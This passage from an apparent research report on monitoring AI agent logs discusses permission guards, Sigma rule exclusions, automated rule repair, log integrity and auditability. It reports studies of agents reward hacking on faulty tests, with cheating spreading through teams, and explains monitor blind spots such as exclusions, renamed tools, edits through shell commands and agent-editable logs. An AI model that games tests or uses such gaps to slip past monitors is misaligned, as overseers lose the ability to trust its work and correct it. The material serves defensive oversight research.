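The permitted list catches the change to `pytest.ini` even though nobody thought of that file in advance. It also raises a false alarm when the bug is in a file that isn't on the list, and it can't detect a bad change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

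Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark that mixes attacks with ordinary tasks. They gave the agents permission to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Many of those tasks require the agent to book, trade or send something. Half of the ordinary tasks that agents completed only without the guard were medical tasks in which LeanGuard had blocked the patient's registration.

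The same policy would be useless for flagging suspicious runs, because it would flag ordinary runs slightly more often than attacks. Sankar and colleagues checked runs by unguarded agents in six of the seven domains for calls that LeanGuard would have stopped. They found at least one such call in 72.6% of the attack runs and 76.2% of the ordinary ones.

A permitted list works much better when it fits the task. Ordinary telecom tasks on DTap rarely require changes, and the success rate on them stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A team could get closer to this result elsewhere by writing a separate list for each task, but someone would have to write and approve many more lists.

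Permitted actions can also do harm. In all 289 attack runs that still succeeded under LeanGuard, the agent changed no data. The harm came from what it told the user, such as a wrong bill amount, and rules about tool calls don't cover what an agent says.

Coding agents pose another problem because they do much of their work through a command shell. LeanGuard stops any call whose effect it can't determine, and general shell commands made up 2,728 of the 5,792 such calls on DTap. A policy for a coding agent would have to either stop most shell commands, which would make the agent useless, or allow them without checking what they do. Logging the files that each command changes would help with both problems, because a rule could then check those files.

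## How detection rules and agent behaviour change after deployment

A rule that works when it is deployed can stop working when the agent, its tools or the log format changes, and fixing one problem with a rule can cause another. No public collection of agent-log rules seems old enough to show these effects over years. The closest record is Sigma, a public collection of security detection rules that people have written and repaired since December 2016. In Sigma, an anomaly is activity that may be part of an attack, whether or not it is unusual.

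### A Sigma rule and its exclusion

A Sigma rule is a short text file that describes a pattern in log records. Software translates it into the query language of whichever log-search system a company uses. This simplified, invented rule raises an alert when someone deletes a scheduled backup:

```yaml
title: Backup task deleted
detection:
  selection:
    event: task_deleted
    task_name|contains: backup
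  filter_upgrade:
    account: upgrade_service
  condition: selection and not filter_upgrade
```

The `selection` block matches any record of a deleted task whose name contains "backup". The `filter_upgrade` block is an exclusion that stops the rule from firing when the upgrade service deleted the task. A maintainer might add it because the backup software deletes and recreates its tasks at every upgrade. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a real case from December 2022, in which upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus software kept triggering a rule about deleted tasks until a maintainer added an exclusion.

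A maintainer can also extend an existing exclusion, for example by listing a second account next to `upgrade_service`. The rule keeps the same blocks and condition line but raises fewer alerts.

Security teams have good reasons to do this. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite Yang and colleagues, who found that one security centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these came from successful attacks, while 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

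### Nine years of added exclusions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran analysed 8,234 revisions that changed the detection logic of 2,355 Sigma rules. For the versions before and after each revision, a program counts the exclusion conditions (E), the values listed inside them (V) and the conditions in the main pattern that restrict what the rule matches (S). It records an added exclusion when

ΔS ≤ 0 and (ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0)

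where Δ is the change from the old version to the new one. The requirement on S is there because maintainers who extend a rule to a new kind of event often add an exclusion to make the new part usable. Such a revision widens the rule overall, so the program counts it separately.

The program found 1,642 revisions that added exclusions and 304 that withdrew them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The average number of net exclusions per rule also rose, from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the collection doesn't explain the trend.

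In 503 of the 1,642 cases (31%), the maintainer only added a value to an existing list. A tool that compares the structure of two versions can't detect these changes. It is easier for a team with executable rules to run both versions on the same stored logs and list every window whose verdict changed.

Most exclusions stay in place for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked 1,584 of them and used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for exclusions still in force when observation ended. They estimate that 89.9% last at least one year and 86.7% at least three. The true figures may be higher, because the program counts an exclusion as removed even when the maintainer removed a different one from the same rule.

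For example, one rule about a Windows backup component collected 27 exclusions. Of these, 24 are still in force, and a maintainer replaced the other three with equivalent ones spelled differently. Some of the exclusions cover whole folders of installed programs. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace the program folder with the exact applications they run, but the public version has kept the broad exclusion for three and a half years.

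To check the program, one author labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations. The rater reached a decision on 58 of the revisions that the program had counted as adding an exclusion and agreed with the program on 48, a precision of 0.828. The estimated recall of 0.911 is uncertain because it depends on a small sample of the 5,861 revisions in which the program found no change to the exclusions. The rater reached a decision on only 13 of these and found no misses, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, the program would have missed about 1,200 exclusions and recall would be about 50%. Such misses would make the accumulation larger than reported. The labels don't directly check the 304 withdrawals, because the rater decided only whether each revision had added an exclusion.

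The maintainers' notes provide independent support. Words such as "false positive" and "noisy" appear in 30.9% of the notes that could be matched to an added exclusion, but in only 3.0% of the notes for revisions that neither added nor removed an exclusion.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion removes the alert that would have prompted a review. The timing of removals fits this explanation: of the exclusions that were removed, 52% were removed within six months and 76% within a year, when somebody probably still remembered them. Maintainers also seemed no quicker to remove an exclusion when no other rule covered the same attack technique, but they removed only 8 of the 71 such exclusions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

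An exclusion can also last because it is correct. If Defender still recreates its tasks at every upgrade, the exclusion from 2022 is still useful. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had no logs from the systems that run these rules, so they couldn't determine which exclusions hide real attacks. They show that an attacker could deliberately satisfy some exclusions, so an old exclusion could be a security gap even if there was a good reason to add it.

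### Widening and narrowing the same rule

Maintainers also widen rules, and in Sigma they do this more often than they reduce false alarms. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) studied the same Sigma history and a collection maintained by Splunk, which sells log-search software. Maintainers revised the detection logic of about 56% of the 6,859 rules at least once. GPT-5 judged the purpose of each revision by comparing the versions before and after it.

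| | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions that widen coverage | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| Revisions that reduce false alarms | 30.2% | 18.0% |
| Revisions that do both | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Purpose unclear | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Median gap between two widening revisions | 125 days | 187 days |
| Median gap between two false-alarm fixes | 32 days | 110 days |

Long and Evans checked GPT-5's labels mainly against a program that compares rule structure, which can confirm what changed but not why. With that caveat, the table doesn't contradict the growth in exclusions, because a maintainer can add both exclusions and new patterns to look for. Neither study ran the rules on logs, so neither shows whether a typical rule now catches more attacks than when it was new.

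In both collections, 56% of rules with at least two revisions of clear purpose alternated between changes that widened the rule and changes that reduced false alarms. For example, one Splunk rule detects new administrator accounts by linking the creation of an account to its addition to the administrators' group. In one version, either event alone could raise an alert. The next version required both, and the one after that went back to accepting either. About 13 months later, the maintainers tried a mixture of the two approaches.

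The repository stores every version of this rule but not the cases on which each version failed. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the stored counterexamples prevent a refuted rule from being adopted again. If the maintainers had kept the false alarms and missed accounts that prompted each change, they could have run both versions on all of them to see whether either passed or a third was needed.

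### Repair driven by false alarms

These histories suggest a risk for automated repair, because a repair loop that receives mostly false alarms will mostly narrow its rules. This is an inference, since no published study appears to have followed such a loop in deployment.

In the earlier calculation, a monitor reads 1,000,000 windows, raises about 1,000 false alerts and misses 20 violations. Reviewers see every false alert, but they learn about a missed violation only from another source, such as a user's complaint. If they learn about 2 of the 20, the loop receives about 500 false alerts for every missed violation.

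Each false alarm is a valid counterexample, and adding an exclusion for it may be reasonable, but together the exclusions can hide many violations from the monitor. Suppose each exclusion also makes the monitor miss 1% of the violations it would otherwise still catch. A monitor that started with 80% recall would have about 48% after 50 exclusions. The share of alerts that are correct may well rise over the same period, so a team that measures only its alerts would think the monitor was improving.

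Security companies publish reports on new attacks, so Sigma's maintainers can find cases their rules miss without relying on their own alerts. This may be why revisions that widen a rule are so common in Sigma. A team that monitors agents needs a similar source of missed cases. When a program revises its rules, the team needs that source even more than Sigma's human maintainers do, because the program can add exclusions as fast as reviewers reject alerts.

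### Safeguards against narrowing

The simplest safeguard is to keep every violation the monitor has missed and run each repaired rule on all of them. If a new exclusion makes the rule miss one again, the loop rejects the exclusion. If the loop can't find a rule that satisfies both the old violation and the new false alarm, it should pass the conflict to a person instead of dropping one of the cases. The evidence for this is indirect. In the regular-expression experiments of Liu and colleagues, the loop succeeded less often when it could accept a candidate that contradicted a stored case. The safeguard can't stop a new exclusion from hiding violations that nobody has found yet.

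Expiry dates would help catch exclusions that are no longer needed. Suppose a team spends March moving a project to a new test framework, and agents have permission to rewrite its tests. The rule that flags changed tests raises hundreds of false alarms, so the loop adds an exclusion for the whole project. If nobody removes the exclusion in April, an agent can weaken a test there in June without raising an alert. An expiry date of 31 March would have brought the exclusion up for review.

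Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose expiry dates for exclusions but did not test them. The workload looks manageable. In Sigma, a collection of more than 3,000 rules, revisions that added exclusions outnumber those that removed them by 1,338, so reviewing each remaining addition once a year would mean about 26 reviews a week. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting with the riskiest exclusions, the 657 of 5,336 excluded file paths that are both broad and easy to satisfy deliberately.

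A reviewer still needs evidence to decide whether to renew an exclusion. A monitor can provide it by periodically replaying recent logs without the exclusions and collecting the windows that they silence:

```python
def silenced(window):
    return base_rule(window) and any(x(window) for x in exclusions)
```

Reviewers can sample the windows that an exclusion silences only if the loop stores each exclusion as a separate function instead of writing it into the body of the rule. Suppose an exclusion silences 400 windows a month. If a reviewer checks 60 of them at random and finds no violations, the share of violations is below about 5% with 95% confidence. At a minute per window, the check takes an hour. It replaces the alerts that the exclusion removed, so it is the most promising of these safeguards if the explanation for why exclusions last is right. There appears to be no published test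 of it on agent logs or on Sigma.

### What automated Sigma writers test

Language models can write Sigma rules, but researchers have mostly tested whether the rules are well formed and resemble their sources. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSigma, which turns written reports about attacks into rules. It splits an attack into single steps, finds existing Sigma rules with similar descriptions and has a language model adapt them. A second model scores each draft and sends it back with comments if the score is below 8 out of 10, for at most five rounds.

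On five reports about the hacking group APT41, all the rules AutoSigma wrote with an OpenAI model could be converted into working queries, compared with 87.4% without the second model. The rules included 95.6% of the traces listed in the reports, such as addresses and file names. On 20 blog posts about cloud security, AutoSigma scored 83% for matching the logic of hand-written rules, while an earlier system scored 74%.

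These checks cannot find false alarms because none of them runs a rule on ordinary activity. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues leave tests on live alerts to future work. The second model may detect that a condition is too broad, but it does so from the text of the rule, without a counterexample.

In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained a small model on existing Sigma rules and had it reproduce 188 unseen rules. They scored the results on format, field names and a language model's rating of the logic. Their model received 8.17 overall, compared with 7.88 for the best general-purpose model. The prompts included field names and sample values from the rule the model had to write, so the task was easier than starting from a threat report. Several other models produced correctly formatted rules with weak logic, which suggests that the fact that a rule converts into a query is weak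 evidence of its quality.

Davaslioglu and Kompella expect an analyst to run each rule on past data before using it. In both systems, then, the first false alarms appear after the automated part has finished, when the usual fix is to add an exclusion. The test-and-repair loop has an advantage because it runs every rule on labelled normal windows before deployment.

### How fast agents change

The tasks that AI agents can complete are quickly getting longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable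 answers, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for the period since 2023.

Agents that work over longer time horizons will probably produce longer logs, even if they don't fail in new ways. If a typical run grew from 200 entries to 2,000, a window of 20 entries would cover 1% of the run instead of 10%, so more of the evidence would fall outside any single window.

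Progress may be speeding up further. METR estimates that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

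An agent's behaviour can also change when its model stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report the fault. When agents based on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

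The cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Violations could therefore be far more common in a team than among the solo agents a monitor was tested on, even if the model and tools stay the same.

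In one experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code instead of copying its teammate's exactly, so a rule that searches for the text of the first cheat would miss such cases. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. But the rate was only 39% when a fresh agent took over with just written notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

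Models reacted very differently. The share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% with no accepted cheats in the record to 86% with one, and for gpt-5.6-terra it rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. These results cover one kind of task, and Vaid cites another study in which a Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. Still, a team that changes models can't assume that its old counterexamples represent the new model's failures, as the different cheating methods in *ImpossibleBench* also suggest.

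METR has investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitor that reads one run at a time is poorly suited to finding collaboration, because each log may contain only part of it.

A change in the log format can disable a rule even if the agents behave as before. Long and Evans describe a Sigma rule that switched to a different source of records and then needed further edits as one field's name changed from `New Value` to `New_Value` and later to `NewValue`. Agent logs have the same weakness because, as Wang and colleagues explain in their survey, the logging framework determines the structured part of the log. If an update renamed the tool `edit_file` to `apply_patch`, the rule about changed tests would stop firing without an error message. A team could detect this by recording a deliberate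 violation after each update and checking that the rule still flags it.

### The delay between a new failure and its rule

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number of failure types that a monitor doesn't yet cover:

L = λW

Here λ is the number of new types that appear per month, W is the average number of months until a rule covers one, and L is the average number uncovered at any time. If four new types appear each month and a rule covers each after half a month, two are uncovered on average. The law holds however irregular the arrivals and delays are, as long as the long-run averages exist.

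The rate of four new types a month is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured it for agents. It would fit a team that finds 27 violations a month, 15% of them of new types, as in the earlier Good–Turing example.

The delay W starts when a failure first occurs, not when somebody notices it. The table shows how much this matters if a new type of failure goes unnoticed for two months.

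| Time to notice | Time to repair | Uncovered types on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Half a month | 2 |
| Two months | Half a month | 10 |
| Two months | One day | 8.1 |

An automated loop mainly shortens repair time, which in this example reduces the average only from 10 to 8.1, while halving the time to notice a failure would reduce it to 6. A team in this position would benefit more from noticing failures sooner than from writing rules faster.

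If one new type in four goes unnoticed and so is never repaired, the number of uncovered types grows by one every month without levelling off. After a year there are 12 unnoticed types, in addition to those waiting for repair.

The number of failure types without a rule can also rise far above the average for a time. If the team adopts a new model every three months and each one brings 12 new failure types on the first day, the rate is still four a month. With half a month per repair, the average without a rule is still two, but just after each change no rule covers any of the 12. The law also doesn't weight failure types by how often they occur. In Vaid's networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, so a single type could cause many violations before its rule was ready.

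### Updating rules or using a language-model monitor

A language-model monitor may shorten both delays. A team can update it by adding a sentence to its instructions, without collecting labelled windows, and the monitor may detect failures that nobody has described. Switching to a better model can also improve it without further work, while rules stay the same until somebody repairs them.

The most favourable evidence comes from Vaid's experiments, in which an AI reviewer read each submitted program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is a best case because the programs answered self-contained problems with one known kind of cheating. The figure also means little without the rate at which the reviewer rejects honest work, since a reviewer that rejected everything would approve no cheats. Even with this reviewer, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, although it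 was nearly always marked as rejected. A monitor that raises an alert but leaves the forbidden solution where other agents can read it may therefore fail to stop cheating from spreading.

Judging a long agent run is harder than checking a short program, and the older Claude monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested missed far more of the cheating on tasks that span many files. Current models are stronger, but their progress is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Whether an agent exceeded a vague instruction also can't be checked automatically, so models may improve more slowly at judging it.

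Rules work best when the policy is clear and the log records the necessary facts. Adding a protected file to a list takes minutes, and the change applies to every later run with almost no extra computation. CodeAD's rules cost a few dollars to write with its default model and took roughly 4 milliseconds per window to run on Thunderbird.

Developers can also run a repaired rule on old logs to find earlier cases of the same failure. Having a language model reread a million archived runs would cost $19,000 at AgentPex's price. Cost also matters for testing, because adding a sentence to a language model's instructions can change its verdicts on unrelated cases. Checking each update on 10,000 stored runs would cost about $190, while retesting a set of rules after every small edit would cost almost nothing.

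Whether rules or a language model is cheaper depends on the number of runs to monitor. If keeping the rules up to date takes 20 hours a month at $100 an hour, the same $2,000 would pay for a language model to read about 105,000 runs. The language model is cheaper for fewer runs than that a month, even before counting the cost of labelling windows for the rules, while the rules are increasingly cheaper as the number rises above it. This comparison covers only cost, and the two monitors would also miss different failures.

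A large deployment could use the language model to find cases that its rules miss. Having the model read a random 1% of a million runs would cost about $190. A new failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 would appear about ten times in that sample, and a monitor with 50% recall would find about five of them. People would also have to check its false alarms, about 100 if it wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. The confirmed cases would let the repair loop learn from missed violations as well as false alarms. A failure that occurs in one run in 100,000 would probably not appear in the sample, but it would become more common if it spread between agents.

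## Whether people can audit the resulting rules

Anyone who knows Python can read an executable rule, but predicting its verdicts, tracing its clauses and finding what it misses are harder. There is little direct evidence that people can do these things with rules written by a language model.

### How much there is to read

Huang and colleagues report the number of rules CodeAD wrote for each dataset and the rules' average length. Multiplying the two gives the approximate size of each monitor.

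| | BGL | Hadoop | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rules | 68 | 23 | 80 |
| Abnormal rules | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Lines in normal rules | 3,507 | 1,210 | 4,275 |
| Lines in abnormal rules | 224 | 48 | 84 |
| Lines in total | 3,730 | 1,260 | 4,360 |
| Statements in total | 890 | 220 | 920 |
| Independent paths in total | 610 | 160 | 630 |

The last row gives the rules' total cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of branching that counts the independent paths through code. At one test per path, an auditor would need about 610 tests for BGL.

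At 300 lines an hour, reading the BGL monitor would take about 12 hours, though line counts somewhat overstate the effort. A normal rule for BGL averages 51.6 lines but only 12 statements, so many of the lines are presumably comments, blank lines or parts of multi-line statements. Comments help a reader, but CodeAD tests only the code, so its tests would not catch a wrong comment.

The six abnormal rules for Thunderbird total only 84 lines, but an auditor can't judge them alone because CodeAD runs the normal rules first. To establish that a failure will raise an alert, the auditor must check that none of the 80 normal rules matches the same window. The normal rules make up 98% of the code and are more complicated. Each has about three parts, and 26% to 31% of those parts combine several conditions with AND or OR.

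A team might be able to shorten this work by removing every normal rule from CodeAD's finished monitor. CodeAD rejects any rule that matches a validation window of the opposite label, so no validation window can match both kinds of rule, and removing the normal rules would change no verdict on the validation set. On other windows, it could only add alerts. Some would be false alarms and others would be failures that the normal rules had hidden. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of each there would be, but a team could find out by running the monitor with and without the normal rules on fresh labelled windows. If there were few extra false alarms, the Thunderbird monitor could shrink from 4,360 lines to 84.

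Huang and colleagues use these statistics and a case study of one rule to show how CodeAD benefits engineers. They say the rules are easy to interpret and acknowledge that the normal rules may take more effort to review, but they didn't test either point with engineers. Engineers are at least used to rule-based tools. In a survey they cite, 75.5% of the log-monitoring tools practitioners used were based on simple rules such as keyword searches.

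### Predicting a verdict from the text

The rule in the case study shows why an auditor can't rely on a description. One part of its code requires at least ten lines with certain error messages, but Huang and colleagues' description requires more than ten. A reader of the description would predict the wrong verdict for a window with exactly ten such lines. The comment in the code mentions only "excessive" errors, so it doesn't give the threshold.

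Most controlled studies of readable models are older than this use of language models. In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared sets of rules that can each be read alone to ordered lists, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. People answered questions about the independent rules faster and more accurately. CodeAD's monitor falls between the two designs. The order within each group of rules doesn't affect the verdict, but every abnormal rule depends on all the normal ones.

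*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the length of rule-based explanations and the number of newly defined terms in them. Longer explanations and more new terms both slowed people down, and new terms had the larger effect. A detection rule that moves its logic into helper functions may therefore be shorter but no easier to check.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) studied people who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because they had too much information to take in. An auditor could learn to predict a rule's verdicts and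 still fail to notice which verdicts are wrong.

These experiments used small models, and many participants had no technical background, so the results may not carry over to engineers reading code. More recent evidence is indirect. Vatsa and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company SonarSource in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before releasing it, and many said it takes more effort to review than human-written code. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked engineers to predict the verdicts of a monitor that a language model wrote.

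A team could test whether reviewers understand a rule by showing them the rule and 50 log windows, asking them to predict whether it raises an alert on each, and comparing their answers with the rule's output. The team would not need to label any data. The windows would need to include many alerts and borderline cases, since a reviewer who always answered "no alert" would do well on a random sample.

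### Judging a repair

Once a monitor is in use, auditors will often have to judge a change to a rule instead of a whole rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's Sigma study provides some evidence of how hard this is. The rater who labelled 120 revisions by hand couldn't decide whether 27 of them (22.5%) had narrowed a rule by adding an exclusion. The rater was undecided on 12% of the revisions where the study's program had found an added exclusion, and on 35% of the others.

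Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that the decision is hard without knowing the environment where the rule runs. The figure comes from one rater, who discussed 15 of the cases with an AI assistant, so it may differ for other reviewers. Comparing both versions' verdicts on stored logs would help, but the reviewer would still need to know whether the changes were right.

AutoCedar, the system that writes access-control policies, lets reviewers judge a policy one small piece at a time. It splits the requirements into sentences and gives each one a permanent tag. A language model then proposes pieces called atoms, each of which defines a term or expresses one requirement. Software removes atoms that can't be correct, such as one that allows no requests. The reviewer sees each remaining requirement atom in plain English next to the sentence it came from, and approves or rejects it.

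In the music-sharing example, a requirement lets band members download tracks. An atom that checks only whether the user's role is "band member" would let a member of any band download the album. The correct atom checks whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this mistake, so the reviewer has to catch it. Whenever AutoCedar's finished policies were wrong, the cause was an error in the target that review is supposed to settle.

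Human review is the part of AutoCedar with the least evidence. In the worked example, another language model did the reviewing. Vatsa and colleagues did run a blinded test in which 14 people read an access request and excerpts from two policies, one by AutoCedar and one written directly by a language model, and chose the policy that handled the request better.

| Scenario | Chose AutoCedar | All answers |
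|---|---|---|
| Health records | 52 (93%) | 56 |
| Gradebook | 30 (71%) | 42 |
| Both | 82 (84%) | 98 |

Of the other 16 answers, eight favoured the directly written policy and eight chose a tie or neither. The participants' explanations show that they noticed real faults, such as overly broad permissions. However, if everyone answered the same questions, the 98 answers cover only seven requests. Participants also chose between two policies, which is easier than an auditor's task of finding an error in one policy with nothing to compare it with. Vatsa and colleagues say that the test doesn't evaluate human review in AutoCedar and can't show how engineers would review policies under deployment pressure.

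### Rerunning a rule and tracing its clauses

To rerun a rule, an auditor needs the same code, log and window boundaries, because the verdict could change if the windows start at a different entry. Suppose a test fails at entry 20 and the agent edits that test at entry 21. If windows of 20 entries start at entry 1, the two events fall into different windows and `test_changed_after_failure` does not fire. If they start at entry 2, the first window contains both events and the rule fires.

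An auditor also needs to read the version of a rule that runs, because converting a rule can change it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran analysed converted Sigma rules and found a one-character exclusion that seemed to disable a whole rule. The conversion had introduced the exclusion.

To trace a clause to its evidence, an auditor needs reliable links between the two. The data that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used listed rule versions separately from the commits that saved them. Matching the two lists by position found the right commit only 19.7% of the time, because one list had been filtered. The wrong matches looked plausible and produced no error message. A repair loop can avoid this by giving every rule, log and counterexample a permanent identifier.

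In AutoCedar, such links make a policy easier to revise. If a reviewer decides that only the album's own producer may download its tracks, AutoCedar withdraws approval of one atom and keeps the rest. It then writes a new policy and checks it against the whole revised target. A reader can also look up the sentences linked to a rule, although Vatsa and colleagues say the links don't prove that the rule came from those sentences.

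### What the log has to supply

An audit of the rules can be no more reliable than the action log the rules are applied to. The log must contain the information the rules need, be protected against changes, and record where each piece of information came from.

A log's completeness is difficult to measure because missing events leave no record. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of it. They suggest running an agent in a test environment that records everything and comparing its ordinary log with that record. This would reveal events that the logging software fails to capture, but not events that go missing only in deployment.

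In the other 2026 survey, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang and colleagues found that logging systems often omit permissions, reasoning and the links between agents. Most of these systems run inside the agent's own software. That gives them useful context, but an agent that can change the software might also be able to change its log. AgentSight, one of the exceptions, observes network traffic and the operating system from outside. Outside records usually contain less information about what the agent was trying to do, and few systems combine inside and outside records.

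Protection against changes to the logs is rarer still. The published descriptions of the systems covered by *From Agent Traces to Trust* don't establish that logs would reveal tampering. Whoever operates the agent could edit, shorten or reorder them. That may be acceptable for debugging, when the operator is also the reader, but not for an outside audit. The survey covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed systems with better protection.

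A hash chain is a standard way to make changes detectable. A hash function H turns data into a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes. Each entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone deletes the test edit at entry 5, the later fingerprints no longer match the log. The operator could recalculate them all, so an outsider has to receive the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. The outsider can then detect changes to anything logged before the last fingerprint arrived, but not events that the logging software never recorded.

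The source of each piece of information also matters. In the survey of provenance, Wang and colleagues distinguish links that software records directly from those that someone infers later and those that the agent reports. In the invented run about `parse_price`, the software recorded the exit codes, while the agent reported that it had fixed the bug. The rule for changed tests relies only on recorded facts, but it doesn't establish that the failure caused the edit. An agent that had already planned to reformat the test file would also trigger the rule. Protecting the log doesn't solve this problem, because people can still draw a wrong inference from an unaltered log.

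### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. GitHub keeps the logs of public workflows for at most 90 days, so the operator of a system covered by these rules would have to store copies elsewhere.

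Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output, and stop the system.

These duties were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that fixes bugs in a shop's pricing code would normally not count as high-risk.

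None of these articles requires readable rules. A company could keep the required logs and monitor them with a trained classifier or a language model, as long as people could oversee the system effectively. Readable rules may help the company show that people can do so.

Many companies have reasons to prepare regardless of the law. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to use AI agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% had a mature system for governing them.

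### An audit record for one repaired rule

A short record could give an outsider most of the information needed for an audit. The invented example below covers the repair that excluded runs with permission to edit `tests/` from the rule for changed tests.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | `test_changed_after_failure`, version 2, with a hash of the code |
| Reason for the change | False alarm when a user asked for new tests because the shop had stopped charging cents |
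| Counterexample | Run B, with the log's hash and the window's first and last entries |
| Supporting run | Run A, in which the agent changed a protected test (entries 3 and 5) |
| Stored cases | Correct on runs A and B and on all 12 older counterexamples |
| Fresh normal windows | No false alarms on 300 windows from separate runs, so a rate below about 1% |
| Fresh violations | None missed among 40 made with `edit_file`, so a miss rate below about 7% for this type |
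| Exclusion | `tests_writable`; expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the permission field changes |
| Known gaps | Edits made with `sed`; changes to `pytest.ini`; edits during a release freeze; a failure and an edit in different windows |

The two limits on error rates hold with 95% confidence. The limit on missed violations doesn't cover edits made with `sed`, so the record has to include the type of edit as well as the number.

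Software can fill in most of these fields as the loop runs. A person should check any reason written by a language model against the counterexample, because it is only the model's account of the change. The Sigma rules lacked an expiry date and a condition for earlier review. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that neither the rule with the Defender exclusion nor its repository records when anyone should reconsider that exclusion. Before removing an exclusion, a maintainer has to know why it exists, whether the reason still applies and whether anything now depends on it.

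The list of known gaps is more useful if each gap comes with an example log. The loop can then test every new version of the rule on these logs and update the list when a repair closes a gap. An auditor can run the same tests to check that the list is accurate.

### Readable rules and false confidence

A readable monitor may be more dangerous than an opaque one if people assume that a rule they understand covers every case. A manager can understand the five-line rule for changed tests in a minute and conclude that the monitor protects the tests, although the rule misses edits made with `sed`. The apartment-price experiment suggests this risk is real.

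A team can measure what a monitor misses whether the monitor uses readable rules, a trained classifier or a language model. The team could list ten ways to make a failing test pass without fixing the bug, insert each one into ordinary runs and count how many the monitor catches. Being able to measure these gaps is therefore not an advantage of readable rules.

An auditor can find a gap in a readable rule by reading it, without testing every case. One line of the rule for changed tests shows that the rule misses every test edit made through `run_command`. With a classifier, the auditor could only try many commands and estimate how often it misses such edits. The text of a rule also shows where to repair it.

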